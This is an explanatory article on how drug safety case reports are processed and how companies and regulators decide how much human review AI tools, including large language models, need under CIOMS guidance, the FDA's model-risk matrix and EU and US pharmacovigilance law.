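# Human oversight of AI in pharmacovigilance: where automation is accepted and where expert review remains

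## How drug safety monitoring works

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines pharmacovigilance as the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harmful effects of medicines. Much of the daily work is handling reports about individual patients. A doctor, pharmacist or patient describes a problem that occurred after someone took a medicine, and trained staff check the report, code it, assess it and pass it on. Companies and regulators have used software for parts of this work since the 1990s and are now testing generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, on the parts that involve reading and writing. How much a qualified person must still check depends on what each step involves.

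Clinical trials cannot fully establish a medicine's safety before it goes on sale. They follow a relatively small number of selected people for a short time, according to WHO's *What is Pharmacovigilance?*, and some side effects emerge only when a more varied population, including people with other diseases, has used the product for long enough. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients on the drug has about a one in four chance of including at least one case.

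The present system grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In response, the WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968 so that countries could share case reports and record them in a common form. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), recounts this history. CIOMS is a Geneva body whose working group on AI drew its members from regulators, industry and universities.

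The marketing authorisation holder, the company legally responsible for a medicine on the market, collects reports and sends those that qualify to regulators. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) run their own databases and also receive reports directly from patients and clinicians. Reports then go to VigiBase, the WHO programme's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden manages. European reports reach VigiBase through the EU's database, EudraVigilance, as EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* describes.

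### One report, from email to regulator

Suppose a nurse emails an ordinary report to the company that sells a medicine, drug X. A 67-year-old woman developed jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes, ten days after starting the drug. She had also just taken amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common antibiotic. She spent two nights in hospital and recovered after stopping both drugs.

CIOMS lists the steps that follow as collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and dissemination to other safety databases. Collection includes looking for reports as well as receiving them. The international standard for this work is EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). Regulators and industry agreed it through the International Council for Harmonisation, and it took effect in the EU in March 2026. Under it, companies regularly screen the websites and social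 media pages they control, and review what patients tell the staff of their support programmes. The guideline also encourages them to search the medical literature, which some regions make compulsory. Whoever receives a report must pass it on unfiltered and keep the reporter's own words.

At triage, staff decide whether the email is a valid case and how urgent it is. They also search for an earlier record of the same episode, since the hospital doctor may have reported it too. During data entry, staff turn the email into coded fields. The US rule, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, lists 34 items, including the patient's weight, the product's lot number and whether the event eased when the patient stopped the drug. Staff code "jaundice" in MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for adverse events, and write the narrative, a free-text account that should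 make sense without any other document. Ideally, it follows the order in which the patient experienced events, which often differs from the order in which the company learned of them.

Intake consists of receiving the report, triaging it and entering the data. In quality control, a second person then compares the record with the source and corrects any errors. A clinically qualified reviewer does the medical assessment next, and the company submits the case electronically. The record made from the nurse's email would still have several gaps after intake.

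| Needed at intake | In the nurse's email | Still to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Woman, 67 | Weight, medical history |
| Event | Jaundice ten days after the first dose; recovered | Calendar dates, liver test results |
| Drug X | Name; patient stopped it | Dose, dates, reason for use, lot number |
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate | Recent use; patient stopped it | Dose, dates, reason for use |
| Reporter | Nurse, with an email address | Telephone number |
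| Hospital stay | Two nights | Whether jaundice was the reason for it |

Staff should ask the nurse for missing information rather than infer it. Under the guideline, companies should avoid "inferences and imputations" in what they submit, and record their own evaluations separately under their own name. If staff worked out a start date by counting back from the date of the email, it would look exactly like one the nurse had supplied once it was in the database.

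### Valid, serious, unexpected

A case report is valid, meaning eligible for submission to a regulator, when it contains an adverse event (or another reportable occurrence, such as an overdose), a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists, and an age or a sex is enough to establish that for a patient. A report that "twenty patients experienced nausea" is not valid because nobody can link the nausea to a particular person. A social media username is also not enough if nothing else shows that there is a real patient behind it. The nurse's email meets all four requirements.

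An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence after taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. An adverse reaction is an event for which a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. Under the guideline, a spontaneous report implies that the reporter suspects the medicine, so the reporter does not need to say so. A company submits reports it has solicited, for instance through a patient support programme, only if it or the reporter sees a reasonable possibility of a causal link. A judgement about cause therefore determines whether the regulator receives a solicited report.

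Seriousness is a regulatory category and has little to do with how bad a symptom feels. An event is serious if it

- results in death,
- puts the patient at risk of death at the time,
- requires or prolongs a stay in hospital,
- causes lasting or significant disability,
- is a birth defect, or
- counts as an important medical event, one that might endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of the outcomes above.

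The first five criteria can often be checked directly against the source. The last requires medical judgement, and the guideline's examples include convulsions that do not lead to hospital admission. The woman's two nights in hospital make her case serious, assuming she was admitted because of the jaundice.

Expectedness depends on the product's label, the official information for prescribers. An event is unexpected if the label omits it or covers only a milder or less specific version. The US rule gives the example of liver tissue death, which is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis. By the same reasoning, jaundice would probably be unexpected if the label for drug X mentioned only raised enzymes. Labels differ between countries, so the same case can be expected in one country and unexpected in another. When the company is unsure, it must treat the event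 as unexpected.

Cases that are both serious and unexpected must reach the regulator as soon as possible and within 15 calendar days. The count starts on "day zero", when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to see that the four elements are present. If the nurse's email arrives on 1 June, the last day is 16 June, even if a helpline contractor doesn't open the email for a week. New medical information starts a new count for the follow-up report, but a correction after an internal quality check does not. Deadlines for other cases are longer and vary by region. In the United States, companies submit these cases quarterly for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

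### What the clinician has to decide

The jaundice case would remain unresolved even if every field were filled in. Under the guideline, the medical reviewer considers whether the evidence supports a diagnosis, whether the patient had the relevant tests, what else could have caused the event and what information is missing. Jaundice is a sign rather than a diagnosis, and gallstones or viral hepatitis could have caused it. Ten days may or may not be a plausible interval for drug X. Amoxicillin-clavulanate is a well-known cause of jaundice, sometimes after the course has ended. The woman stopped both medicines, so her recovery is consistent with either being the cause. The phrase "had also just taken" leaves unclear how far the two treatments overlapped.

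Four FDA scientists try to distinguish in general terms between tasks that can be automated and those that still need expert review. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a task computable when people can define its inputs and outputs, specify the processing precisely enough to trace it, and measure the quality of the result by reproducible criteria. Checking whether a report has its four minimum elements meets that test. Judging whether a drug caused an event in a particular patient does not, because nobody has yet written down the expert's reasoning as steps that a computer could follow. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree. In assessing seriousness, for example, a reviewer can find in the source whether the patient was admitted to hospital, but often can't find whether the event might have endangered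 her.

### From single cases to signals

A single report rarely proves much. The FDA warns users of its public database that a report does not establish that the drug caused the event, that the information in it may be unconfirmed, and that reports cannot show how often a reaction occurs. Reports are mostly useful in aggregate, so safety staff read series of similar cases and run statistical screens for drugs and events that appear together more often than expected. They are looking for a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and an event and deserves investigation.

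They then prioritize the candidates, check whether each is credible and, if it is, evaluate it against other evidence such as trial data, epidemiological studies and what pharmacologists know of the mechanism. They dismiss some signals and keep others under observation. A confirmed risk can lead to a new warning on the label or a letter to doctors. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of the potential signals it has found in its database.

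Mistakes at intake affect this stage too. If the woman's record omits the antibiotic, her case looks like stronger evidence against drug X than it is. If the nurse and the hospital doctor both submit reports and nobody links them, one patient is counted as two.

### How many reports there are

In March 2026 the FDA said it had been processing about 6 million adverse event reports a year in seven databases. That total covers everything the agency regulates, including vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics and animal drugs. The agency is replacing them with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System, which has already taken over from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for human medicines.

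The FDA's new public dashboard held 32,815,201 adverse event reports for human drugs and biological products on its opening day, 11 March 2026, according to Lakhan's *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (2026). Of these, 54.6% were serious but not fatal and 8.8% involved a death. The agency received 2,081,379 reports in 2025, or about 5,700 a day. Yearly totals rose from 1.2 million in 2014 to 2.1 million in 2018 and have stayed between 2.1 and 2.4 million since. This looks more like a plateau than the steady increase Lakhan describes, although late reports may still raise the totals for the most recent years.

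VigiBase is larger, with more than 40 million reports from over 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to its resource profile, *VigiBase* (2026). About four fifths of these reports were on medicines and the rest on vaccines. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found 42.4 million reports a year later, or 39.5 million after removing likely duplicates. About 70% of the reports had arrived within the previous ten years.

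None of these numbers is a count of harmed patients. Panajotovikj and Mestres also counted the FDA's reports, using the agency's data service for programmers, and found 26.3 million at the end of 2025, about 6.5 million fewer than the dashboard showed ten weeks later. Fewer than 400,000 of the missing reports could have been new arrivals. Different ways of counting follow-up versions may account for some of the rest, as CIOMS notes that its own chart of FAERS may include several versions of the same case. Counting multiple versions matters less for workload than for science, since somebody has to process each one.

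CIOMS concludes that, because of the pressure of volume and regulation, automation in pharmacovigilance is "no longer an option but an essential need". The volumes explain why companies and regulators want automation, but they are not evidence that a given tool is good enough for a given step.

### Rules, trained models and large language models

The oldest kind of automation is a rule that a person writes, such as one that flags a case if age, sex, initials and date of birth are all blank. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can read the rule. But rules work poorly on free text. A search for "jaundice" will miss a patient who wrote that her eyes had gone yellow.

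A task-specific model learns to do one job from examples. To train a model to find adverse events, for instance, people mark the events in a large set of narratives, and a training program adjusts the model until its output matches their marks. Some organisations have routinely used task-specific models to find duplicate reports since at least the 2010s. Wu and colleagues point out that these models are comparatively easy to document and validate, and that their failures tend to be stable.

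Developers train a large language model (LLM) more generally, first to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and then to follow instructions. The user types a request, such as "list every medicine in this email with its start date", and the model generates an answer piece by piece, selecting each piece from likely continuations. The same model can also translate the email, summarise it or draft a reply to the nurse without retraining for each task.

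The same mechanism can produce a hallucination, output that reads plausibly but has no support in the source. If an LLM is asked for the start date of drug X, which the nurse did not give, it may leave the field blank or make up a likely-looking date. Its output can also change with the wording of the request, which makes validation harder. Wu and colleagues expect the practical solution to be an LLM that handles the language and calls on rules, dictionaries and small models for steps that need a fixed, traceable result.

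The research so far fits that division of labour. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026. In these studies, LLMs performed more consistently on narrowly defined extraction and classification tasks than on open-ended clinical reasoning. However, most of the studies used past data or standard test sets, or were proofs of concept, and few used a model in live work.

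### Recall and precision

Nearly all such tests measure recall, the share of true targets that a system finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are true targets. For example, suppose a company receives 1,000 emails, of which 50 describe an adverse event. If a program flags 60 emails and 45 of those describe one, its recall is 90% (45 of 50) and its precision is 75% (45 of 60).

Recall = 45 ÷ 50 = 90%

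Precision = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

The program missed five events and raised fifteen false alarms. Many studies combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.82. Accuracy would be a poor guide. The program sorted 980 of the 1,000 emails correctly, or 98%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 95% and miss every event.

Developers can adjust how readily a program flags possible problems, but reducing missed problems usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. In the studies of drug interactions and signals that Kim and colleagues reviewed, LLMs often caught most of the true problems but also raised many false alarms. At intake, a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, but a missed email may never become a case, and then no later check on the database will find it.

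## Degrees of human oversight and how they are chosen

CIOMS makes the amount of human oversight depend on risk. An email filter's misses, for example, need closer checking than wrong MedDRA terms, because a wrong term stays in the record, where somebody may still correct it. CIOMS describes the forms of oversight with three terms from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

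Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision the system takes part in. If an LLM fills in the fields for the jaundice case and an employee confirms or corrects each record before it moves on, that employee is in the loop.

With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while people design and monitor it. The LLM's record would go straight to the medical reviewer, and staff might check one record in fifty against its source and track the error rate.

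Human-in-command means that people oversee the use of the system as a whole. They decide whether, when and how to use it and how much discretion staff keep, and they can override it. They also consider its wider legal, social and ethical effects.

All three degrees of oversight can apply to one system. In an example from CIOMS, people first decide to build a tool, which puts them in command. Experts then help define its purpose and assemble reference data, which counts as on the loop. Once the tool is running, staff may check its output from time to time (on the loop) or take part in each run (in the loop). Asking whether a product "has a human in the loop" is therefore too vague, because the answer can differ between steps.

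CIOMS acknowledges that sources draw the boundaries between the terms differently, and its own report is a little inconsistent. The definitions above come from its chapter on oversight. In the executive summary, a human is in the loop when the decision is "the end result of a human-machine interaction", and on the loop when the machine decides autonomously or "otherwise returns a result that is checked by a human". The employee who checks every record is in the loop by the chapter's definition but arguably on the loop by the summary's, so a company could truthfully use either term for the same arrangement. A description would be more informative if it stated which outputs a person sees and whether the person sees them before they take effect.

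### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose the employee approves every record without reading it. By the chapter's definition she is still in the loop, because she is able to intervene, but in practice the LLM decides alone. The summary's wording works better here because a click hardly counts as interaction. CIOMS notes that human review does not guarantee accurate output, warns of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), and wants quality assurance to cover the oversight as well as the AI. A company could start by measuring how long its reviewers keep a record open and how often they change one. But if a reviewer has changed nothing in 2,000 records, the company can't tell from that count alone whether the model is excellent or she isn't reading.

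Some systems pass a case to a person only when its confidence score is low, which CIOMS treats as an intermediate arrangement. A person is in the loop for those cases, but for the rest people are at most on the loop, and only if someone monitors them. Calling the whole system human-in-the-loop would be misleading, because mistakes made with high confidence go through without review. In the nurse's email, the phrase "had also just taken" might well produce a low score for the date the antibiotic ended, so someone would check it, but nobody would check a start date for drug X that the LLM had made up and scored highly. The company therefore has to measure how often high-scoring records are wrong in its own cases.

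A company can also use a second model to check the first. CIOMS calls this AI-assisted human oversight, which is an accurate name if a person resolves the cases where the models disagree. If the second model corrects the first automatically, the two form a larger automated system that still needs human oversight.

The second model helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each model misses 5% of adverse events, and an event is caught if either model flags it. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses one event in 400. But two LLMs trained on similar text may fail on the same oddly worded emails, in which case the pair could miss almost as many events as one model alone. A plain search for liver terms is much cruder but less likely to fail on the same emails.

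### Leaving people out, and checking less

CIOMS says that, as a rule, some human oversight is always required. If an organisation has nobody in or on the loop in a pharmacovigilance process, even a supporting one, it should justify this with a risk assessment and act to reduce the risk. These requirements are consistent only if having a human in command counts as oversight. For example, a company might let a duplicate detection tool run unmonitored, but people would have made that decision and could reverse it.

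The assessment covers the technology, its place in the process, how likely errors are, what harm they could do and how easily staff would notice them. CIOMS advises particular caution with generative AI because its output varies, its training data are opaque, and reviewers can mistake its hallucinations for fact. The organisation should document the assessment, the test results and the criteria for tightening or relaxing quality control.

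CIOMS also allows for less checking as evidence accumulates. A company might begin by having people review a high proportion of the output. If the system then does well on measures chosen in advance, and experts who examine samples agree that it does, staff can gradually check less often, check fewer cases or check them in less depth.

Staff can also increase human review again after reducing it. If a tool that rates seriousness is found to have missed serious cases, they might review every case it rated non-serious until they understand the fault. They can also retrain the tool or withdraw it. After any modification, they should focus their checks on what changed. Even a static system that outperformed people in validation needs monitoring, since its performance may decline over time.

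The chapters on risk and oversight set no numbers for any of this. The working group understandably wanted principles that would outlast the present technology, but as a result, two companies with the same tool and the same test results could choose quite different levels of checking and both claim to follow CIOMS. Gradually reducing checks is also difficult in practice, because people learn less about the system's errors as they check less, so each further reduction is based on less evidence than the last.

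### The FDA's model-risk matrix

The FDA's non-binding draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) contains a more explicit method for rating risk. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 high-level turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The draft applies to AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about drugs, including AI that processes adverse event reports. It excludes uses that only save effort and do not affect patient safety or the quality of drugs and studies.

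A company first states the question that the model will help to answer. It then describes the model's role and any other evidence that bears on the question. After that it rates two factors:

- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, relative to the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA recommends considering both the severity of the harm and its probability.

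Model risk rises with the model's influence on a decision and with the consequence of a mistake. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug in clinical trials can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation in hospital. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks the fill volume of every vial of an injectable drug from images. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium.

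The same two ratings can be applied to the jaundice case, although the FDA has not done so.

| Task and arrangement | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard emails that seem to contain no adverse event; nobody reads them | High | High: the case never enters the database | High |
| Draft an opinion on whether drug X caused the jaundice; a clinician also reads the source and decides | Low | High: the evidence about drug X is distorted | Medium |
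| Write to the nurse for missing details; nobody reads the message first | High | Low: staff can ask again | Medium |
| Suggest earlier reports of the same episode; staff confirm each match | Low | Low: one patient is counted twice among millions | Low |

Some of these ratings are open to dispute. The rating for duplicates follows CIOMS, which expects missed duplicates in a very large database to have little or no effect on patient safety. That seems right for common events, but a signal for a rare event may rest on five reports, and counting one of them twice then matters a good deal. Wrongly merging reports from two patients would be worse, because a real case would disappear.

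The severe rating for discarded emails is reasonable because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Losing one report will seldom change anything, since the FDA receives about two million a year, but a filter that does not recognise "her eyes had gone yellow" could drop every report about drug X that uses such words, and these are the reports that would make up a liver signal.

Of the two factors, a company can change only the model's influence. The FDA wants decision consequence rated independently of how anyone uses the model, so adding a human reviewer lowers the risk only by lowering the model's influence. If the clinician in the second row merely signs the draft, both the model's influence and the risk are high, regardless of the written procedure.

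A company's reasoning could also become circular, because CIOMS has organisations choose oversight according to risk but lets them count existing oversight when they rate that risk. A company might rate its causality tool as medium risk because a clinician reviews every draft, then use that rating to justify reviewing only one draft in ten. The other nine would then be accepted without review, so the medium rating would no longer apply. The company can avoid this by rating the risk again under the proposed level of review before adopting it.

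The matrix has no numerical scale, and the FDA says using it takes expertise and judgement. Canada's government has a more mechanical method for automated decisions in its own departments. As CIOMS describes it, officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned. Scoring makes the result easier to reproduce, though someone still had to decide how to weight the questions.

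### Computable tasks

A risk rating shows how much a mistake would matter, but not whether the task can be specified well enough to hand to a machine and the result then measured. Wu and colleagues try to capture this with the idea of a computable task, which has explicit inputs, outputs, steps and tests of quality.

A program that checks the nurse's email for the four minimum elements reads the text and returns a yes or no for each, perhaps with the words that support it. Rules can define what counts as an identifiable patient, and staff can test the program on emails whose answers they have already agreed on.

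Causality assessment lacks both traceable steps and agreed answers. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which human reviewers all agreed on a two-way causality classification in only about 61% of cases, so the rest have no firm reference answer.

The proposed criteria for how computable a task is include how standardised the input is, how easily people can verify and audit the output, how much the task relies on clinical judgement, how much error is tolerable, and the regulatory consequences of a mistake. The last two are about risk. A task does not become harder to specify because its errors are more serious, so it seems clearer to keep "computable" for tasks that people can specify and measure, and to rate the harm separately.

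LLMs do not easily meet the requirement that people can trace the processing. When an LLM finds a start date in an email, nobody can follow its steps as an inspector can read a rule. Wu and colleagues want LLMs to call on separate tools, which would help because the system can log each call for people to inspect. For simple extraction, verifying the output may be enough, because a person can compare the date with the email in a few seconds. A person cannot check a causality opinion that quickly, so the reasoning behind it matters much more.

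A task can also be computable even though no current program does it well. Wu and colleagues consider extracting key safety concepts a good candidate for automation, but both models in their pilot study on FDA case reports scored low. BioBERT, a small language model they trained on annotated reports, reached an F1 score of 0.54. Llama 4, a general-purpose LLM from 2025 that they used without such training, scored 0.42.

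The scoring was strict about where each phrase began and ended. The team presents the comparison as an illustration rather than a definitive test, and newer or better-adapted models may do considerably better. The task is still computable in a practical sense, because a company can repeat the measurement with each new model to see whether its performance is good enough.

### The view before large language models

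Four years earlier, two FDA officials had judged readiness mainly by performance. In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, Ball and Dal Pan (2022) asked whether AI was ready to process and evaluate case reports. The article appeared in May, six months before the release of ChatGPT. They argued that a system's F1 score would have to approach 1.0 before its output could be used without human review. The required score would depend on the harm an error could cause, and would probably have to be nearly perfect if a mistake could hide an important signal.

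The published systems fell well short of that. In one study of case processing, scores ranged from 0.36 for finding the sentences that described the event to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation. A tool for judging seriousness scored between 0.76 and 0.79, and a causality tool scored 0.71 against the assessments of a company's own safety staff. Ball and Dal Pan concluded that full automation was unlikely in the near term and that a human in the loop would be necessary for the foreseeable future.

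An F1 threshold is simple, but it weighs missed events and false alarms equally. The email filter with 90% recall and 75% precision scores 0.82. A filter with 75% recall and 90% precision would get the same score but miss 12 or 13 of the 50 adverse events instead of five. Ball and Dal Pan note that recall may matter most when the aim is to find events that a company must report.

The threshold also works poorly for matters of judgement. Where experts disagree with one another, no system can score close to 1.0 against all of them. Ball and Dal Pan suggest a more forgiving test for such cases, under which a system might be a candidate for full automation if experts see no obvious pattern in its errors and those errors resemble the experts' own differences of opinion. They do not say how to establish this in practice.

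Ball also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which retains much of the earlier view. In both papers, causality assessment stays with human experts because there is no account of how those experts reason. By 2026, however, the FDA scientists regard some routine steps, such as checking the minimum criteria for a case, as good candidates for "high confidence computation". They expect the boundary between automated and human work to move as models and ways of testing them improve. They argue for human control partly because an assessment has to convince a human expert, and only people can judge whether it is trustworthy. They add "at least for now", and the argument depends on that qualification because it describes whom the present system must satisfy rather than a limit on what AI can work out.

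### When a computable task can do grave harm

Computability and risk often call for the same degree of oversight. Suggesting duplicates is computable and usually low in risk, while causality assessment is neither. The two criteria can still conflict, because computability determines whether a company can measure a system's error rate, while risk determines what error rate is acceptable. For instance, there is no formula for a good follow-up question to the nurse, but a poor one does little harm, so a company might let an LLM send such messages with light monitoring.

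The email filter is the more difficult combination because the task is computable but errors are grave. Ball and Dal Pan discuss a similar problem, an algorithm that spares experts from reading reports with too little information for a causality assessment. A threshold strict enough to keep every valuable report still leaves experts many poor ones to read, while a looser threshold saves more time but loses some valuable reports. As safeguards, they suggest that experts could check a sample of the excluded reports, though a small sample would probably miss some mistakes, and that a separate rule could search for events of special concern, such as liver injury. The company could also limit the algorithm to drug-event pairs with so many reports that a few errors would not change the conclusion.

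The same approach would suit the mailbox. Suppose the company sets the filter cautiously, so that it passes 200 of the 1,000 emails to staff and discards 800. Any case the filter misses is among the 800, so staff cannot find it by reading the 200, however carefully. If the company reviewed only the flagged emails, it could say it had a human in the loop, but it would have done nothing about missed cases, the most important error. The extra checks belong on the discarded emails. A rule that retrieved any of them mentioning both drug X and a liver symptom would give the nurse's email a second chance of being reviewed, and staff would still read far fewer than 1,000 emails.

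Seriousness ratings also call for more review in one direction than the other, at least when a tool can find the answer in the text, such as whether the email mentions a hospital stay. Wrongly marking the jaundice case as serious mainly creates unnecessary urgent work, but if the tool wrongly marks it as non-serious, a report due within 15 days may wait for the next quarterly submission. A company could accept the tool's "serious" ratings with occasional checks and have a person confirm every "non-serious" one until it had good evidence that the tool rarely missed serious cases.

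A person does not always have to check a computable task, even when errors would be grave, because people miss emails too. Ball and Dal Pan sensibly require the human and the AI together to perform at least as well as the people they replace. To apply this standard, a company has to know how many adverse events its own staff overlook, which it can find out by having a second team read the same emails independently. If the filter and its safeguards miss fewer events than the staff did, and the errors are not concentrated in one drug or one kind of reporter, there is a good case for having people monitor the filter instead of reviewing each of its decisions. A company cannot make this comparison for causality assessment because it has no agreed set of right answers.

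## What drug law requires of companies and qualified staff

Neither the EU's pharmacovigilance legislation nor the US reporting rules expressly require a person to read every report, which matters to companies that want staff to monitor software instead of reading each case. Both sets of rules make the company responsible for sending reports on time and for having procedures to handle them. EU law adds requirements about staff, including one named person in charge of the whole pharmacovigilance system. The rules call for human judgement only on particular questions, such as whether an event was medically important.

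### European law

The basic EU text is *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). Member states write its requirements into national law, and most of the duties fall on the company. The company must run a pharmacovigilance system and, "by means of" that system, evaluate all information scientifically, consider how to reduce risks, and act where necessary. The directive does not specify who or what carries out the evaluation.

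Some of the company's duties concern results. It must record every suspected adverse reaction that comes to its attention, and it may not refuse to consider reports that patients or health professionals send electronically. It must report serious reactions to EudraVigilance within 15 days, wherever they occurred, and non-serious reactions from within the EU within 90 days. Unlike the US deadline, the EU deadlines do not depend on whether the label already mentions the reaction.

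Suppose the nurse works in the EU and her email about the jaundice arrives on 1 June. If a tool wrongly rates the case as non-serious, the deadline in the company's database becomes 30 August instead of 16 June. The company is in breach from 17 June, even if nobody there has read the email.

The duty to get the data right is less strict. The company must "establish procedures in order to obtain accurate and verifiable data", collect follow-up information and submit updates. One wrong start date probably doesn't break this rule, but repeated errors would suggest that the procedures don't work.

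*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) contains the detailed requirements and applies directly in every member state. It requires companies to have enough competent, qualified and trained people for their pharmacovigilance work. They must also have quality control, which the regulation defines as monitoring and evaluating how well they have set up their processes and how well those processes run. Checking either every record or a well-designed sample could satisfy that definition.

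The company must store information so that others can interpret and verify it, and it must be able to trace each report. It must also be able to reconstruct when and how it made each decision on a safety concern. It must keep data on a medicine while the medicine is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards. By then the supplier of an LLM will almost certainly have withdrawn the version that processed the nurse's email, so nobody will be able to run it again. The company would therefore need to save the email, the model's output and the version number when the model processes the email.

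The EU published a new directive and regulation on medicines on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December and mostly apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a paediatric research network. Companies therefore have about two more years under the present rules. Before adoption, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a text that kept the qualified person role and required member states to set penalties for breaches of pharmacovigilance duties.

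### The qualified person

Under the 2001 directive, every company must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for establishing and maintaining the pharmacovigilance system. The company must give regulators the person's name and contact details.

The qualified person needs adequate theoretical and practical knowledge but does not have to be a doctor. If the person lacks basic medical training, the European Commission's 2012 regulation requires a medically trained person to assist, and the company must document that assistance. This requirement does not oblige a doctor to review each case.

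The qualified person at a large company also could not read every report. If the company received 300,000 reports a year, reading them all in 250 eight-hour days would leave 24 seconds for each. The legislation allows for delegation, since it requires the company's master file (the document that describes its pharmacovigilance system) to list the tasks the qualified person has delegated.

It is less clear whether the qualified person can delegate a task to software. Module I of EMA's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices describes delegation to suitably qualified and trained individuals, under the qualified person's oversight. An LLM is not an individual in that sense. It is safer to treat the LLM as a tool and name an employee who is responsible for the step that uses it. If an LLM enters cases without review, for example, the master file could name the head of case processing as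 the delegate and describe the LLM as part of the process.

The company must also give the qualified person enough authority to influence the quality system and the pharmacovigilance work. A company would struggle to meet that requirement if its IT department could replace the model behind case intake without telling her. In practice, she needs to be able to demand tests of the tool, restrict its use or have it switched off. This requirement is the closest the law comes to what CIOMS calls human-in-command.

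### What European guidance adds

EMA's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025) explains that EMA and the national authorities develop this guidance under the directive. The modules generally use "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can depart from a recommendation, but it should expect an inspector to ask why.

The second revision of Module VI, which covers case reports, took effect in November 2017. It recommends that companies check data entry and coding either systematically or through regular random samples. European guidance therefore allows some routine work to go without a second check.

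The module's advice, however, predates LLMs and was written for manual data entry. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, and if a model handles Portuguese badly, a random sample of 200 records might miss the problem because it contains no Portuguese emails. A company that automates data entry would do better to sample separately by language, product and type of reporter.

Guidance on the clinical part of the work is more demanding. The ICH guideline's description of the medical reviewer's role is probably the best authority for the common belief that a clinician has to review individual cases. But it is guidance, so a company could try to show that another arrangement meets the legal duty to evaluate information scientifically. This would be hard to show for the jaundice case, where evaluation mostly means weighing one drug against another.

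### The US rules

The main US rule, § 314.80 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to "promptly review" all adverse event information it receives from any source, foreign or domestic. The company must also have written procedures for the surveillance, receipt, evaluation and reporting of adverse events. The rule does not specify who must do the review, and it has no equivalent of the EU's qualified person. The counterpart rule for biological products such as vaccines, § 600.80, also requires written procedures.

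Three parts of § 314.80 do refer to someone's judgement:

- An event is life-threatening if it put the patient at immediate risk of death "in the view of the initial reporter".
- An important medical event can count as serious on the basis of "appropriate medical judgment".
- An event from a study after approval needs an urgent report only if the company "concludes" that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

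The nurse judges whether the jaundice was life-threatening, so a program only has to find and record her opinion. "Appropriate medical judgment" is harder to assign to software. A company could argue that its doctors exercised that judgment when they wrote and tested the tool's criteria. That argument is plausible for a fixed list of conditions, but much less so for an LLM that assesses each case without fixed rules.

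The company must also promptly investigate every serious and unexpected case. If it can't get more information, it must keep a record of its unsuccessful attempts. An LLM could write to the nurse for the missing dates, but the company would need to log the messages and any failure by the nurse to reply.

In an older inspection manual, archived in 2004, the FDA went further than § 314.80. It told inspectors that 21 CFR 211.25 requires qualified personnel to investigate and evaluate adverse events. If inspectors found serious deficiencies, they were to look into staff numbers and qualifications, "especially if the firm utilizes computerized reporting". The manual doesn't bind companies, and its reading of 211.25 is not obvious, because that regulation sets out qualifications for people who work in drug manufacture. Still, the manual shows that more than twenty years ago the FDA did not regard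 a computer system as a reason to employ fewer qualified people.

The FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if the company does not keep the required records and make the required reports. EU member states must set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaches of the EU rules. Neither set of rules makes an exception for reports missed because of a software error.

### Vendors and the models behind them

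Many companies pay contractors to process cases. Under EU law, a company that subcontracts pharmacovigilance tasks remains responsible for ensuring that an effective quality system covers them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) tightened the rules for these contracts from 12 February 2026. Contracts must now describe each party's role, how the parties exchange safety data and how audits will work. The contractor must accept audits by the company and inspections by regulators, and it needs the company's written consent before passing a task to anyone else. The same terms apply to any further subcontractor.

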